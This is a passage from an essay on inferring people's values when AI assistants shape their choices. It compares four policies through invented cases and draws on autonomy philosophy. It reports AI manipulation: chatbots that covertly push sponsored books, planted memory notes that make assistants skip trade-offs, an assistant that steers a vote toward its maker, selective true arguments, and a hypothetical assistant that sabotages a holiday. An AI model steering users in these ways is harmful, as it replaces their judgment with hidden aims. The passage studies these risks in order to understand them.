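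Kenton and colleagues use similar reasoning to question a proposed safeguard for recommender systems. The safeguard would reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions wouldn't increase the reward. But developers usually fit such a model to past users' clicks. If people started reacting to posts differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to how its posts change people, which Kenton and colleagues consider a sign of goal-directed influence.

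In an assistance game, a robot helps a human without directly observing what the human wants, and both receive the same score. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all of the human's and robot's decisions to one agent, which they regard as a mistake and hope to correct. Until they do, the algorithm could not distinguish Ana from an assistant that fully shared her goals. It could also treat them as one agent if the assistant had spent a year changing her goals to match its own.

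### Measuring how goal-directed something is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the test for giving only a yes or no, and for relying on an undefined distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanisms", which are variables that describe how the others behave. The mouse's choice of direction is an ordinary variable, and its rule for choosing is a mechanism. We can describe essentially the same mouse with or without mechanisms, but the algorithm finds an agent only if we include them.

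Their alternative measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. It takes a possible goal and considers Boltzmann-rational choosers who pursue it with varying reliability β, from random to perfect. It then finds the β that best predicts what the system did. For a single decision between two options, the score in bits is

max over β of the average of log₂ π_β(choice) − log₂(½),

where π_β(choice) is the probability that such a chooser would make the observed choice. This is the improvement over predicting by coin toss. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 out of a possible 1.

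Ana's score depends on which goals we test. If the assistant always recommends work, the goal of working and the goal of following the assistant's advice both score 0.33 bits. If the assistant chooses its advice by coin flip, the goal of working scores 0.01 bits and the goal of following the advice scores 0.46. These scores agree with the compression calculation, but MacDermott and colleagues warn against reading much into goals that closely describe a system's own actions. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does.

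The score also depends on the boundary. The table applies the measure to the case where the assistant always recommends work and the possible goal is for Ana to work.

| Decision-maker | What we treat as its surroundings | Score in bits | Highest possible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | The assistant's advice | 0.33 | 1 |
| The assistant | Ana's response to advice | 1 | 1 |
| Ana and the assistant together | Neither of them | 0.33 | 2 |

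The assistant gets the maximum score when it is scored alone, because recommending work is its best way to get Ana to work. When the two are scored as a single decision-maker, the assistant's advice adds nothing to the score, because a single decision-maker that wanted to work could do so without first recommending it to itself.

A sign that always read "take the shift" would get the same maximum score as the assistant if Ana obeyed it as often, because the measure uses only behaviour under present conditions. Kenton and colleagues would change the conditions and see that the sign stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure to behaviour under such changes might fix this problem.

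Another of their results shows why it is hard to tell a means from an end. If a system can affect a distant goal only through some intermediate outcome, it will seem at least as directed towards that outcome as towards the goal. So if the advice can affect Ana's renewal only through her satisfaction, an assistant designed to secure renewals will seem at least as directed towards her satisfaction as towards her renewal. An observer of its ordinary behaviour couldn't tell which of the two it was designed to secure, but the prepaid subscriptions would help.

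The measure can also find a narrower goal than the real one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the score for the true goal halved, since reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting goal hardly changed, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if it wanted only those. A learner could make the same mistake about Ana if it saw her repeatedly accept the most convenient of several things she would have liked equally.

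Their method is more practical than the earlier test, and they provide code for simple environments. But a record of past choices isn't enough to use it, because someone has to try different policies in the environment and see what happens. That is easy with a simulated mouse and much harder with Ana's life.

### Several boundaries in one system

Both methods start from variables that the researcher has chosen, and this choice can change what they identify as the decision or the goal. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the goal if the correctness of the reading is left out. Similarly, a model that includes Ana's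 choices but leaves out the assistant's advice may attribute decisions to her that the assistant largely made.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that nobody can measure agency without first adopting a frame, which includes a boundary and a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal. They repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who can count it as part of themselves or part of the world, depending on what they are doing. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a formal test for whether a system's physical workings are consistent with having beliefs and goals, but they too must first decide what counts as the system.

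One way to avoid choosing is to let the system draw its own boundary. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests that an agent might be a physical system that defines and maintains its own borders and originates its own actions. This definition would probably exclude the assistant, because a company runs and repairs it, while Ana's body repairs itself. It might also exclude a memory implant because a clinic had to service it, which seems a poor reason if the implant's owner relied on it as much as Inga relies on her memory.

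Depending on the variables, these methods can find an agent in Ana, in the assistant, in the two together, and in the assistant combined with the company that trains it. These agents overlap, and some contain others, so the methods don't find a single boundary. Jørgensen and colleagues expect agency to appear at several levels, and they measure how far different voting rules turn a group of voters into one collective agent. In some of their cases, whether a group counts as an agent also depends on the standard of rationality applied.

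Some boundaries are still better than others. If the company retrains the assistant to favour work and Ana resists, a model that treats Ana and the assistant as one agent will predict their behaviour badly. That model might still be best for a researcher who wants to know how Ana's household will respond to a rent increase. A regulator who wants to know why the advice changed needs a model that includes the company.

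However, a learner can't use predictive success to decide whose values to serve. Firms that adjust their prices to maximise profit are agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but that doesn't mean their profit deserves as much weight as Ana's welfare. Failing to recognise a person whose welfare matters would be a worse mistake. Kenton and colleagues observe that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some situations and "manipulable like tools in others". If an assistant manipulated Ana so thoroughly that she stopped responding to her own pay and tiredness, the test might no longer identify her as an agent in decisions about shifts. A learner that served whichever agent it found would then serve the assistant's goals because the manipulation had worked.

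## Should the AI be left out when a person's values are inferred?

Since formal tests can't tell a developer whose values to serve, the developer has to choose a policy for dealing with Ana's assistant.

The learner can treat the assistant's output as something Ana perceives, like a weather forecast, and infer her values from how she responds. We can call this the input policy. Under the pair policy, the learner treats Ana and the assistant as one decision-maker and infers the pair's values. Under the removal policy, it estimates what Ana would choose without the assistant. Under the endorsed-tools policy, it counts a tool as part of Ana only if she endorses it, understands it and can stop using it.

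When the assistant always recommends work, the pair policy implies that Ana prefers work (she works 82.5% of weekends), and the removal policy implies that she prefers rest (she would work 30%). Under the input policy, the answer depends on whether she follows the recommendation because she believes she can't afford to rest or because she is glad not to have to decide. The endorsed-tools policy might count the assistant's arithmetic, which she can check, but not its recommendations.

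The input policy and the removal policy both treat the assistant as separate from Ana, but only the input policy lets her keep what she has learned from it. An argument for leaving out the assistant's goals can easily turn into one for leaving out its information, but leaving out the information needs a separate defence.

The endorsed-tools policy needs a standard for what counts as understanding a tool. *Cyborgism*, a proposal for how alignment researchers should use language models, contrasts tools that extend a person's agency with a "genie", to which the person hands over all their agency. Its main example is Loom, an interface that displays many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user prunes the branches and learns to predict roughly what the model will do. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) suggests that users should be able to recognise an assistant's actions as ones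 they would or could have taken themselves. Both standards are useful, but people could meet them and still be influenced in the way writers were in the co-writing experiments. Those writers accepted suggestions they agreed with and ended up writing about the assistant's topics.

The table shows what a learner would conclude under each policy in three invented cases. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, gets ready for lunch because a memory aid reminds him that his sister is coming. A reader buys a book that a seller paid a shopping assistant to promote. Alice, who once asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, asks for pizza and settles for soup.

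| Policy | Otto's memory aid | The reader's shopping assistant | Alice's adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | He wants to see his sister | Unclear, unless the learner knows what the sellers paid for | She responds to a reminder of her own request |
| Pair | He wants to see his sister | The reader likes promoted books | She wants soup |
| Removal | He doesn't mind missing her | The reader's unaided taste | She wants pizza |
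| Endorsed tools | Depends on whether he can still endorse the aid | The assistant doesn't count if its steering goes unnoticed | She wants soup, if she can still drop the adviser |

### Otto's reminders

Researchers are already building aids like Otto's. *Co‐creating CUE‐D* (Dove, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice assistant based on language models that prompts people with dementia through daily tasks. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* reports a pilot trial with people who had early dementia or mild cognitive impairment. After 12 weeks, those who received a voice-assistant programme reported using more memory strategies than the control group. Larger and longer trials are needed to show whether this improves their memory.

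Without his aid, Otto forgets that his sister is coming for lunch and goes for a walk. A learner using the removal policy would wrongly conclude that she doesn't matter much to him. *Cognitive disability and embodied, extended minds* (Drayson and Clark, 2020) considers what it means for impairment and rehabilitation that outside tools can extend what our brains do. If the aid restores part of Otto's memory, removing it before asking what he wants is like taking away someone's glasses before asking which painting they prefer.

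Disability law gives a similar reason to keep the AI in. The CRPD Committee, which monitors the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, holds that an impairment must never be a ground for denying someone legal capacity. It asks states to support people in making decisions, so that others respect their will and preferences. A learner that disregarded every choice Otto made with support would fail to respect his.

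The pair policy gets the lunch right, but it can also attribute other people's wishes to Otto. Suppose his daughter worries when he goes out alone and has set the aid to suggest television instead. The learner would then infer that he loves television. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, an interview study with people with dementia and family caregivers, reports critics' concerns that such technology might limit people's decisions, monitor them constantly or create new dependencies.

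The input policy can distinguish the reminder, which gives Otto a fact he cares about, from the suggestion, which steers him. It works less well if the aid prompts every step of his day, because he then makes few choices the learner can interpret.

The endorsed-tools policy is hardest to apply to the people who most need help. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* points out that people with dementia may not remember a conversation with a robot the next day. Otto may forget that he agreed to the aid, and may be unable to explain it or turn it off. A developer could rely on consent he gave earlier in his illness, or ask him again each morning. His daughter could also vouch for the aid, but she would then be deciding for him. The CRPD Committee criticises substitute decision-making because it has deprived many disabled people of their legal capacity.

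### A bookseller's chatbot

The case for leaving the AI out is easier to make for a shopping assistant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) show how much such an assistant can change what people choose. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books in a real Kindle catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from it. When a search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, readers chose one 22.4% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, they did so 61.2% of the time.

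Under the pair policy, a learner would conclude that most of these readers preferred sponsored books, although the researchers had picked those books at random. In the experiment, a learner using the input policy could correct for this, because any excess over 20% must come from the promotion. Real sellers might promote the books with the highest margins, or those they expect a particular reader to buy. The learner would then need to know what the sellers had paid for and how the chatbot had responded.

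The removal policy does well here, partly because the chatbot doesn't seem to have helped readers much. They enjoyed using it more than the search engine, but they were no more confident that their book would suit them. Still, removing the chatbot would leave them with the search engine, which also ranks books by algorithm and may sell the top places too. Without either, they would have to look through the whole catalogue.

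Readers liked the chatbot, so a test based only on endorsement might count it as part of them. Also requiring that they understand the chatbot seems like a good safeguard, because only 22.3% noticed any steering. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed, though it also persuaded fewer people (40.7%).

But telling people about the steering barely helped. Salvi and colleagues warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. The chatbot may have given them good reasons to want those books, but it could presumably have made an equally good case for many of the others. Readers who fully discounted the promotion should therefore have chosen sponsored books much less often. To understand a tool in the sense that matters here,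 a person would have to know how it changes their choices, which they can't learn from a label.

### An adviser that Alice chose

Alice's case is harder because she chose the adviser to restrain her. If she would order pizza without it, the removal policy counts pizza as what she really wants and ignores her reason for getting the adviser. The pair policy counts the soup as what she wants and ignores her wish for pizza.

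*The self-unalignment problem*, which presents alignment researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, explains why neither choice is enough. It models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and an aggregation mechanism, Σ, that turns what the parts want into action. For example, one part of Alice wants pizza and another wants to stay healthy. People are "self-unaligned" in that the actions Σ produces may not serve all of their parts.

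An AI that aligns itself with the output of Σ will systematically neglect some parts. It may also learn how the parts work and change them to get more approval. In Kulveit's example, someone asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant could do this by making them stop caring about their friends, family, sports and art. This would fulfil the request but sacrifice most of what the person cares about.

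An assistant can also go wrong by serving a person's parts directly. In another example, someone asks for help choosing a nice holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner deliberation, concludes that they would eventually want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight. It may be right about what some parts want, but it has overridden the way the person actually settles conflicts between those parts.

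In this model, Alice's adviser changes Σ. The removal policy uses the output of her old Σ, and the pair policy uses the output of the new one. The best reason to prefer the new Σ is that she chose it herself and can say why. The endorsed-tools policy would count it for the same reason. But that policy requires that she can drop the adviser, and an adviser she can drop whenever she wants pizza won't restrain her.

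A delay might solve this. The adviser could hold Alice to her request on Friday night but let her cancel it on Saturday morning. If she keeps renewing it, the learner has good evidence that the commitment is her own. The learner should still note what she asks for on Fridays, because someone who begs for pizza every night for a year may have set a rule that is too strict.

Her endorsement also shouldn't extend automatically to everything the adviser could do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could choose among AI advisers or decline to use one. They declined 12% of the time when the AI would only advise them, 27% when it would draft something and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks involved different situations, so the 27% figure is harder to compare with the others. Alice might similarly welcome a reminder but object if the adviser cancelled her order.

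### Whose goals get counted

The bookseller's chatbot illustrates a general problem with the pair policy. An assistant's output depends partly on what its maker trained it to do and on who pays for it. If a learner infers values from what the pair does, it will count the maker's aims as the user's.

Outsiders can add their aims too. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that store notes about their users' preferences. With neutral notes, two models never settled a choice that depended on the user's values without explaining the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference in the notes, the models settled such choices without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of their answers. A web page can plant such a preference, and the user can't tell from the answer that the assistant left something out. Under the pair policy, whoever wrote the page would have added to the user's values.

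An AI could even vote for itself. Suppose a city wants to know whether its residents would like an AI company to run some public services, and 40% would say yes if they decided alone. The company's own assistant always recommends yes, and its users follow 75% of its advice, as Ana does. They say yes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 85% of the time. If a share *s* of residents use the assistant, overall support is

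0.4 + 0.45*s*,

which is a majority once *s* passes about 22%. The company could win without improving its proposal, just by getting more people to use its assistant.

Votes count in full even when voters follow a newspaper or a chatbot, because an election gives people the right to decide, whatever influenced them. But a learner is supposed to find out what people want, so it can't treat the influence as irrelevant.

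Some people also say they want AI to stay out of their decisions. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, because they wanted to decide for themselves or wanted AI to be impartial. Leaving the assistant's goals out would respect that wish.

### What people lose when the AI is removed

These arguments concern the assistant's goals and don't justify removing its information. Suppose the assistant correctly tells Ana that she has misread her loan agreement and can afford to take weekends off. If the assistant were removed, the learner would estimate what Ana would choose if she still believed she owed the money. Ana also no longer tracks her own budget, so her choices without the assistant might reflect bad arithmetic more than her values.

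The removal policy would work less well for some people than for others. Someone with a good memory who writes easily and understands contracts may make much the same choices without AI, so the policy would capture their values fairly well. It would do worse for Otto, or for someone who uses a chatbot to answer official letters in a second language. About half of the British writers who preferred an AI's paragraph to their own said that it reflected their opinion better. A learner that accepted only unaided writing would favor people who can express themselves without help.

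It is also hard to decide what to remove. Search engines use machine learning, and phone keyboards predict the next word. Ana's friend may have asked a chatbot before telling her to take the shift. We would have little left to study if we removed everything that AI had influenced. Removing only chatbots would still leave the influence of a search engine that sells its top results.

A better test than asking whether something is AI is whether the tool, or the company behind it, has a stake in the person's choice, because this addresses the reason for exclusion more directly. A calculator gives Ana the same total whether or not she works on Saturday, but the maker of her assistant may earn more if she chooses one option over the other. This test doesn't draw a sharp line either, because a company's stake can be small or hidden.

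The input policy is therefore a sensible default. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that a well-used language model is something people consult rather than an extension of their minds, because they shouldn't automatically accept what it tells them. On this view, the learner should count how Ana weighs the assistant's advice and the facts it gives her, but not how the assistant weighs her options. This requires a good model of why she follows advice, and her choices alone may not provide one.

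### Where in the world is the answer?

The alignment researcher Alex Flint raises a more basic question about any plan to learn what is good by studying part of the world, namely which part contains that information.

Flint imagines a rainforest where humans live alongside many other species. Someone wants to introduce a powerful AI to help the whole ecosystem flourish, but doesn't know what flourishing means or how to weigh one creature's welfare against another's. They plan to have the AI work this out by examining part of the system. If they choose one person's toe, the plan will fail, no matter how long the AI studies it or how sophisticated its method is. A rabbit is hardly more promising, even if the AI simulates the rabbit reflecting for ages with a powerful computer.

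Many real proposals would examine a human brain. Flint asks why we should expect the relevant information to be inside the brain rather than outside it, without claiming that it can't be inside. Flint's own intentions have developed through encounters with the world, so a scan of a younger Flint would not have contained them.

This is a reason to look beyond Ana's brain when inferring her values. What she comes to care about may depend on people she hasn't met yet, and her assistant's records may describe her past year more accurately than her memory does. The pair policy covers more than her brain, but what it adds includes a company's servers and the goals the company trained into its model.

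The learner can search the larger region for information about Ana without serving every goal it finds there. Her bank statements reveal a lot about her priorities, but that doesn't mean the learner should also serve the bank. The learner can treat the assistant's records the same way. Flint's problem is harder because it concerns what is good for a whole ecosystem, which we might not be able to determine from one person's values even if we knew them perfectly.

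Deciding what to examine also involves judging what matters. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of hunger. Hungry people may be less charitable and think less clearly, so we might leave hunger out of a model of someone reasoning about ethics. But our capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of why we sympathise with others. A developer who leaves out hunger, or Otto's memory aid, has already taken a position on what good moral reasoning requires.

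### Giving people computers to reflect with

The example about hunger is part of a criticism of *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). Indirect normativity means specifying a process for working out what is good, instead of specifying the answer. As Christiano summarises the proposal in *formalizing value extrapolation*, we put a detailed simulation of a person's brain in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful computers, and adopt whatever values it eventually settles on. Nobody has to run the simulation, because an AI could try to reason about what the simulated person would conclude. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but thought it was precise enough for people to state clear objections.

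The simulated person would have a lot of help. Christiano expects them to soon use the computers to make themselves a pleasant place to work and to create a community of simulated people to work with. They might later build AI systems. Anyone who wants to exclude all AI when inferring values would have to reject this procedure, along with others that let people use powerful tools to find out what they would want if they knew more.

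These tools could also change the person. One commenter on Christiano's summary argued that it would be too hard for one person to organise such a community without their own values drifting. Another worried that someone with unlimited computing power might create an attractive companion and put off the task indefinitely. Christiano conceded that a person's values might change in such an environment, for example because they would realise they were in a hypothetical situation.

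The commenters also discussed whether to exclude the AI that would later act on the result. If that AI could influence the simulated person, it might get them to choose values that are easy to satisfy. One suggestion was for the simulation to take no input from the AI and simply output its answer. The people inside the simulation could let the AI in later, once they were capable enough to do so safely.

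A developer could exclude only the AIs that have a stake in the person's answer and leave the person's other tools in place. Ana, for example, would reflect without the assistant that will later act on her answer, or any assistant whose maker profits from it. She could still use a calculator, her own records and an AI from a company that gains nothing from her decision. That AI could have biases of its own, so she might do better to consult several.

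### An assistant that is always right

Even a good assistant with no stake in the answer might leave little of the person to learn from. *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012), a short story known as "The Whispering Earring", is about an earring that gives its wearer advice. It first whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer keeps it on, it advises them on major decisions, and later on small ones like breakfast. Its advice is always better than what the wearer would have come up with alone, and none of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following it. Eventually it whispers individual muscle movements, which the wearer carries out by reflex. Wearers usually become rich and much loved, but when priests prepare their bodies for burial, they find that the neocortex, which we associate with language and deliberation, has wasted away.

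One reader wrote that it wouldn't matter who was living such a good life. Alexander asked in reply whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived a similar but better life.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, a 2026 essay, defends the earring. It argues that if wearers keep their memories, goals and relationships after their neocortex has withered, the earring must be doing what the neocortex used to do. If identity depends on psychological continuity, the wearer may therefore have moved into the earring instead of dying. The essay compares the earring to ADHD stimulants, which help its author do what they already wanted to do. It also suggests that the earring's opening warning gives wearers a chance to refuse if they hold a different theory of identity.

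A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to the essay that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the chess program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. This shows a gap in the defence. A faithful copy of a person's mind would make the same decisions as that person, but the earring makes better ones, so it has replaced their way of deciding. That matters most to people who value working things out for themselves, and may not feel like a loss to someone who only cares about the result.

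For a learner, the removal policy fails completely here because a long-time wearer without the earring may be unable to choose at all. The input policy also fails because the wearer no longer considers how to respond to a whisper. The pair policy works only because Alexander stipulates that the earring is always right about what will make the wearer happiest. A real learner can't assume this, because it is what the learner is trying to find out. People's records could also show no regrets if an assistant had changed them until they approved of its advice. The essay accepts that current language models differ from the earring because nobody can guarantee that they are honest or preserve their users' values.

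One commenter on the original story proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever gave advice without a plausible rationale. This is close to the endorsed-tools policy. Wearers would miss good advice they couldn't understand, but they would keep practising the judgment they need to evaluate the rest.

### What remains after removal

Most people who use an assistant can still choose without it, so the removal policy can be applied to them. But the policy corrects only for current assistance, because the assistant's past influence on a person still affects the unaided choices that the learner is estimating.

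Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can happen within a single shopping session. After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the choice again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, even though the chatbot was no longer advising them and they now knew its purpose. The researchers had chosen the promoted books at random, so these may have been good books, and wanting one is a small preference. But asking people again without the chatbot would not have shown what they would have chosen if they had never talked to it.

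In the earlier example where Ana's taste moves towards the assistant's recommendations, removing the assistant makes less difference the more it has changed her. Removing it in the first round lowers the learner's estimate from 82.5% to 37%, which is 7 points above her original 30%. Removing it in the tenth round lowers the estimate only from 50.7% to 49.7%, almost 20 points above where she started.

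## Which values formed under AI influence should count?

After ten rounds of advice, Ana would take about half the weekend shifts even without her assistant, and a learner has to decide how to treat that preference. If it counts her present values whatever their origin, it must also count the converted Bob's love of conspiracy theories. It could instead use the values Ana held before she had an assistant, but that would fix her preference at 30% of weekend shifts, even if she had come to like the work for good reasons that the assistant merely pointed out. This approach also wouldn't work for people who grow up with AI and have no earlier values to go back to.

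Philosophers of autonomy had a similar problem long before AI. Everyone's desires have causes, so they needed some other way to tell when a desire is a person's own. They mostly wanted to know when people act freely or deserve blame, which is slightly different from asking which values a learner should count, but their tests can be applied to Ana.

### Does she approve of the value?

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wanting something from wanting to act on that desire. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving, one who hates it and one who is glad of it. The unwilling addict gives in to the craving despite wanting to resist it. The willing addict's craving is their own because they approve of acting on it.

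This test doesn't require a value to have formed without outside influence, so Hayek's point that people learn nearly all their wants is no objection to it. The learner can also ask Ana whether she wants to be someone who cares this much about extra pay. If she says that she can't stop checking for shifts and wishes she could, the learner should give less weight to the shifts she takes as evidence of what she values.

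If Ana says yes, the assistant may have helped produce that answer. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants and practical goals up to commitments about who one is and abstract values such as security. The approval Frankfurt had in mind belongs with the commitments about who one is. If a year of advice has led Ana to think of herself as someone who works, it has changed the layer that the test relies on. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people persist with a failing course of action once they have invested in it. Ana may approve of working weekends partly because she has already given up so many.

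Asking whether a person approves of her own approval doesn't help much, since an influence that reached one level can reach the next. Frankfurt later suggested that the questions can stop when she is satisfied with a desire, meaning she has no inclination to change it. A thorough manipulator would produce that satisfaction too. Frankfurt accepted this, and held that someone could still be responsible for acting on a whole new character that a manipulator had given them.

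That may be right about responsibility. Ana's manager can expect her to turn up for a shift she agreed to, no matter who talked her into it. But a learner has to decide which outcomes to help bring about, and a person's satisfaction is a poor guide to that if a manipulator can produce it.

### Would she accept how she came to have it?

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) tests approval with a case close to Ana's. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over the years, she has come to want that life. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean, who wants Beth to publish more, secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and approves of this when she reflects on it.

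Ann and Beth now have much the same values and endorse them equally, but Beth's devotion doesn't seem to be her own in the way that Ann's is. According to Mele, this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values. If that is right, a learner needs to know a value's history to tell whether it is the person's own, and a brain scan or a questionnaire about the present isn't enough.

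Ana's history is much less drastic. Her assistant gave her advice that she could read and reject. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers a test for such cases. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to how it was developing. Christman adds that their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and that their lack of resistance must not be due to something that impaired their ability to reflect.

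In one way, this is easier to apply to an assistant than to a parent, because the assistant's logs may contain every recommendation from the past year, while nobody can replay the dinner conversations that made Ana careful with money. If she read the logs and found that the assistant had advised her to work in 49 of 52 weeks, including the weekend of a close friend's birthday, would she object?

That depends on whether the present Ana or her earlier self reads the logs. The present Ana may think the assistant did her a favour. Her earlier self would probably be dismayed, but she isn't a neutral judge either. Many twenty-year-olds would be dismayed to learn that they will one day prefer a quiet evening at home, yet the later preference is still their own. Christman's extra conditions would exclude a reader whose judgment the process had damaged. But to apply them, someone has to decide what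 counts as undamaged judgment about work and free time, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the test.

Salvi and colleagues ran something like this test on a small scale. They told readers which books the chatbot had been promoting, and most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. These readers may have really wanted it by Christman's standard, but since the chatbot had been promoting random books, it seems more likely that learning how a want arose often isn't enough to undo it.

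The test can also exclude too much. Someone may owe their honesty to a father who beat them for lying, or their pacifism to a war. They would have resisted the process if they could, but they wouldn't give up the value now. Christman later proposed asking whether a person who understood the history would feel alienated from the value, which handles these cases better. But the answer to this question again depends on how the person feels now, and careful brainwashers could keep Beth from feeling alienated from her new devotion.

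### Could she have stopped or turned back?

*The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 series of essays by the alignment researcher Nora Ammann, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann takes "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy concerns how it came to power, not how well it governs. In the same way, we might judge how someone's values changed without first deciding whether the new ones are better.

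Ammann gives examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that jazz has something valuable he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he can. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each of them directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley, who is harder to classify, has no view of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Finley could have closed the app, but didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company's commercial interests influenced which videos appeared.

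Ana's case falls between Daniel's and Finley's. Unlike Finley, she asked for the advice, but she asked about particular shifts and never set out to change how much she cares about work.

Ammann's approach spares us from asking the changed Ana to judge the change, and it protects her from a learner that would freeze her at 30%. But the ability to turn back can't be a strict requirement. Parents can't undo having a child, and the experience often changes what they care about, yet nobody thinks a learner should ignore their love for the child.

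One way to develop the idea is to require that the change come through reasons. But an assistant could meet this requirement and still steer Ana by choosing which true and relevant reasons to give her. Suppose there are ten true considerations about weekend work, five for and five against, and each one she hears moves her log-odds of working by 0.3 in its direction. If she hears all ten, she still works on 30% of weekends. If she hears only the five in favour, her log-odds rise from −0.85 to +0.65 and she works on 66% of weekends, even though she has heard nothing false and remains free to change her mind.

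The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest that an assistant can steer real writers in much this way.

No adviser can mention everything relevant, so selection alone can't disqualify a change. Ana's new view is a problem because it depends on her not hearing what the assistant left out. We could check this by giving her the five missing considerations, and in the invented example she would go back to 30%. If a real person in her position heard them and stayed at 66%, a learner would have better grounds for counting her new taste, although by then she might have a car loan and be unable to afford what she used to prefer. Someone would also have to compile the missing considerations, and another AI asked to do it would make its own selection.

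### Letting her own standards decide

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI proposal is meant to avoid imposing an outside standard. Ku's code first matches a person's brain with a decision algorithm. It then identifies the person's higher-order criteria, the standards they use to decide what to value or how to decide, and works out what they would value if they made decisions that were better by those standards. Their conscious desires count for little unless the standards support them.

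Ku first tried to extract the person's higher-order criteria and reason from them directly, but came to think that the brain is too messy for this. The revised method simulates many possible futures of the brain and combines the values they arrive at, somewhat like votes in a parliament. A future counts for more if its changes in value satisfy the person's higher-order criteria, and for less if its values changed for unrelated reasons, such as noise, bias or mere association. Ku calls the absence of such distortion "agential identity" and includes it so that the result reflects the person's own dispositions.

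A commenter asked how the method would recognise a distortion, since what is a bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another. In reply, Ku proposed judging each change by the person's own higher-order criteria. Coming to care less about money, for example, could then be a distortion in Ana but legitimate in her brother.

Another commenter raised a worry close to ours, that many people are caught up in status games that make them want to freeze their moral views. Ku replied that such pressures influence people's moral beliefs, but that the method follows correct reasoning from the standards underlying those beliefs. This is a good reply if the pressures haven't changed those standards.

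An assistant might change a person's higher-order criteria. Suppose Ana used to decide how to live by thinking over how her weeks had felt, and now decides by asking what her assistant would suggest. A scan would record this new criterion as hers. Futures in which she follows the assistant would then count for more, and a future in which she drifted back to her old way of deciding would count for less, because her present criteria wouldn't have produced that change. The penalty meant to prevent distortion would therefore protect a distortion that happened before the scan.

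Ku's method can partly handle this problem because it lets a person's standards overrule one another. As a crude example, suppose Ana has four equally weighted standards. One is to defer to the assistant. The other three, which include not letting anyone use her, all count against deferring once she understands how the habit arose. A future in which she stops deferring satisfies three of the four standards. If the assistant had altered three of them, the same future would satisfy only one.

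So the method can correct some tampering, but not if the tampering also changed most of the standards Ana would have used to object to it. A developer could add a rule that disregards any standard acquired from a system with a stake in it. That might be wise, but the rule would be the developer's standard, not Ana's.

### What counts as distortion in a transcript

Sharma and colleagues needed criteria that a language model could apply to a single conversation with Claude. Under their instructions, the model marks a user's value judgments as distorted only if the user took on a value or moral stance from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. Regretting how things turned out or feeling generally unsure about one's values isn't enough. If the evidence is unclear, the model outputs "unknown".

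The instructions also list signs of legitimate development. The user might push back before reaching a position, feel clarity or relief, or connect the new view to deeper commitments. Someone who says "I've decided" shows more ownership of the view than someone who says "you convinced me". A change that follows from correcting a factual mistake is legitimate too.

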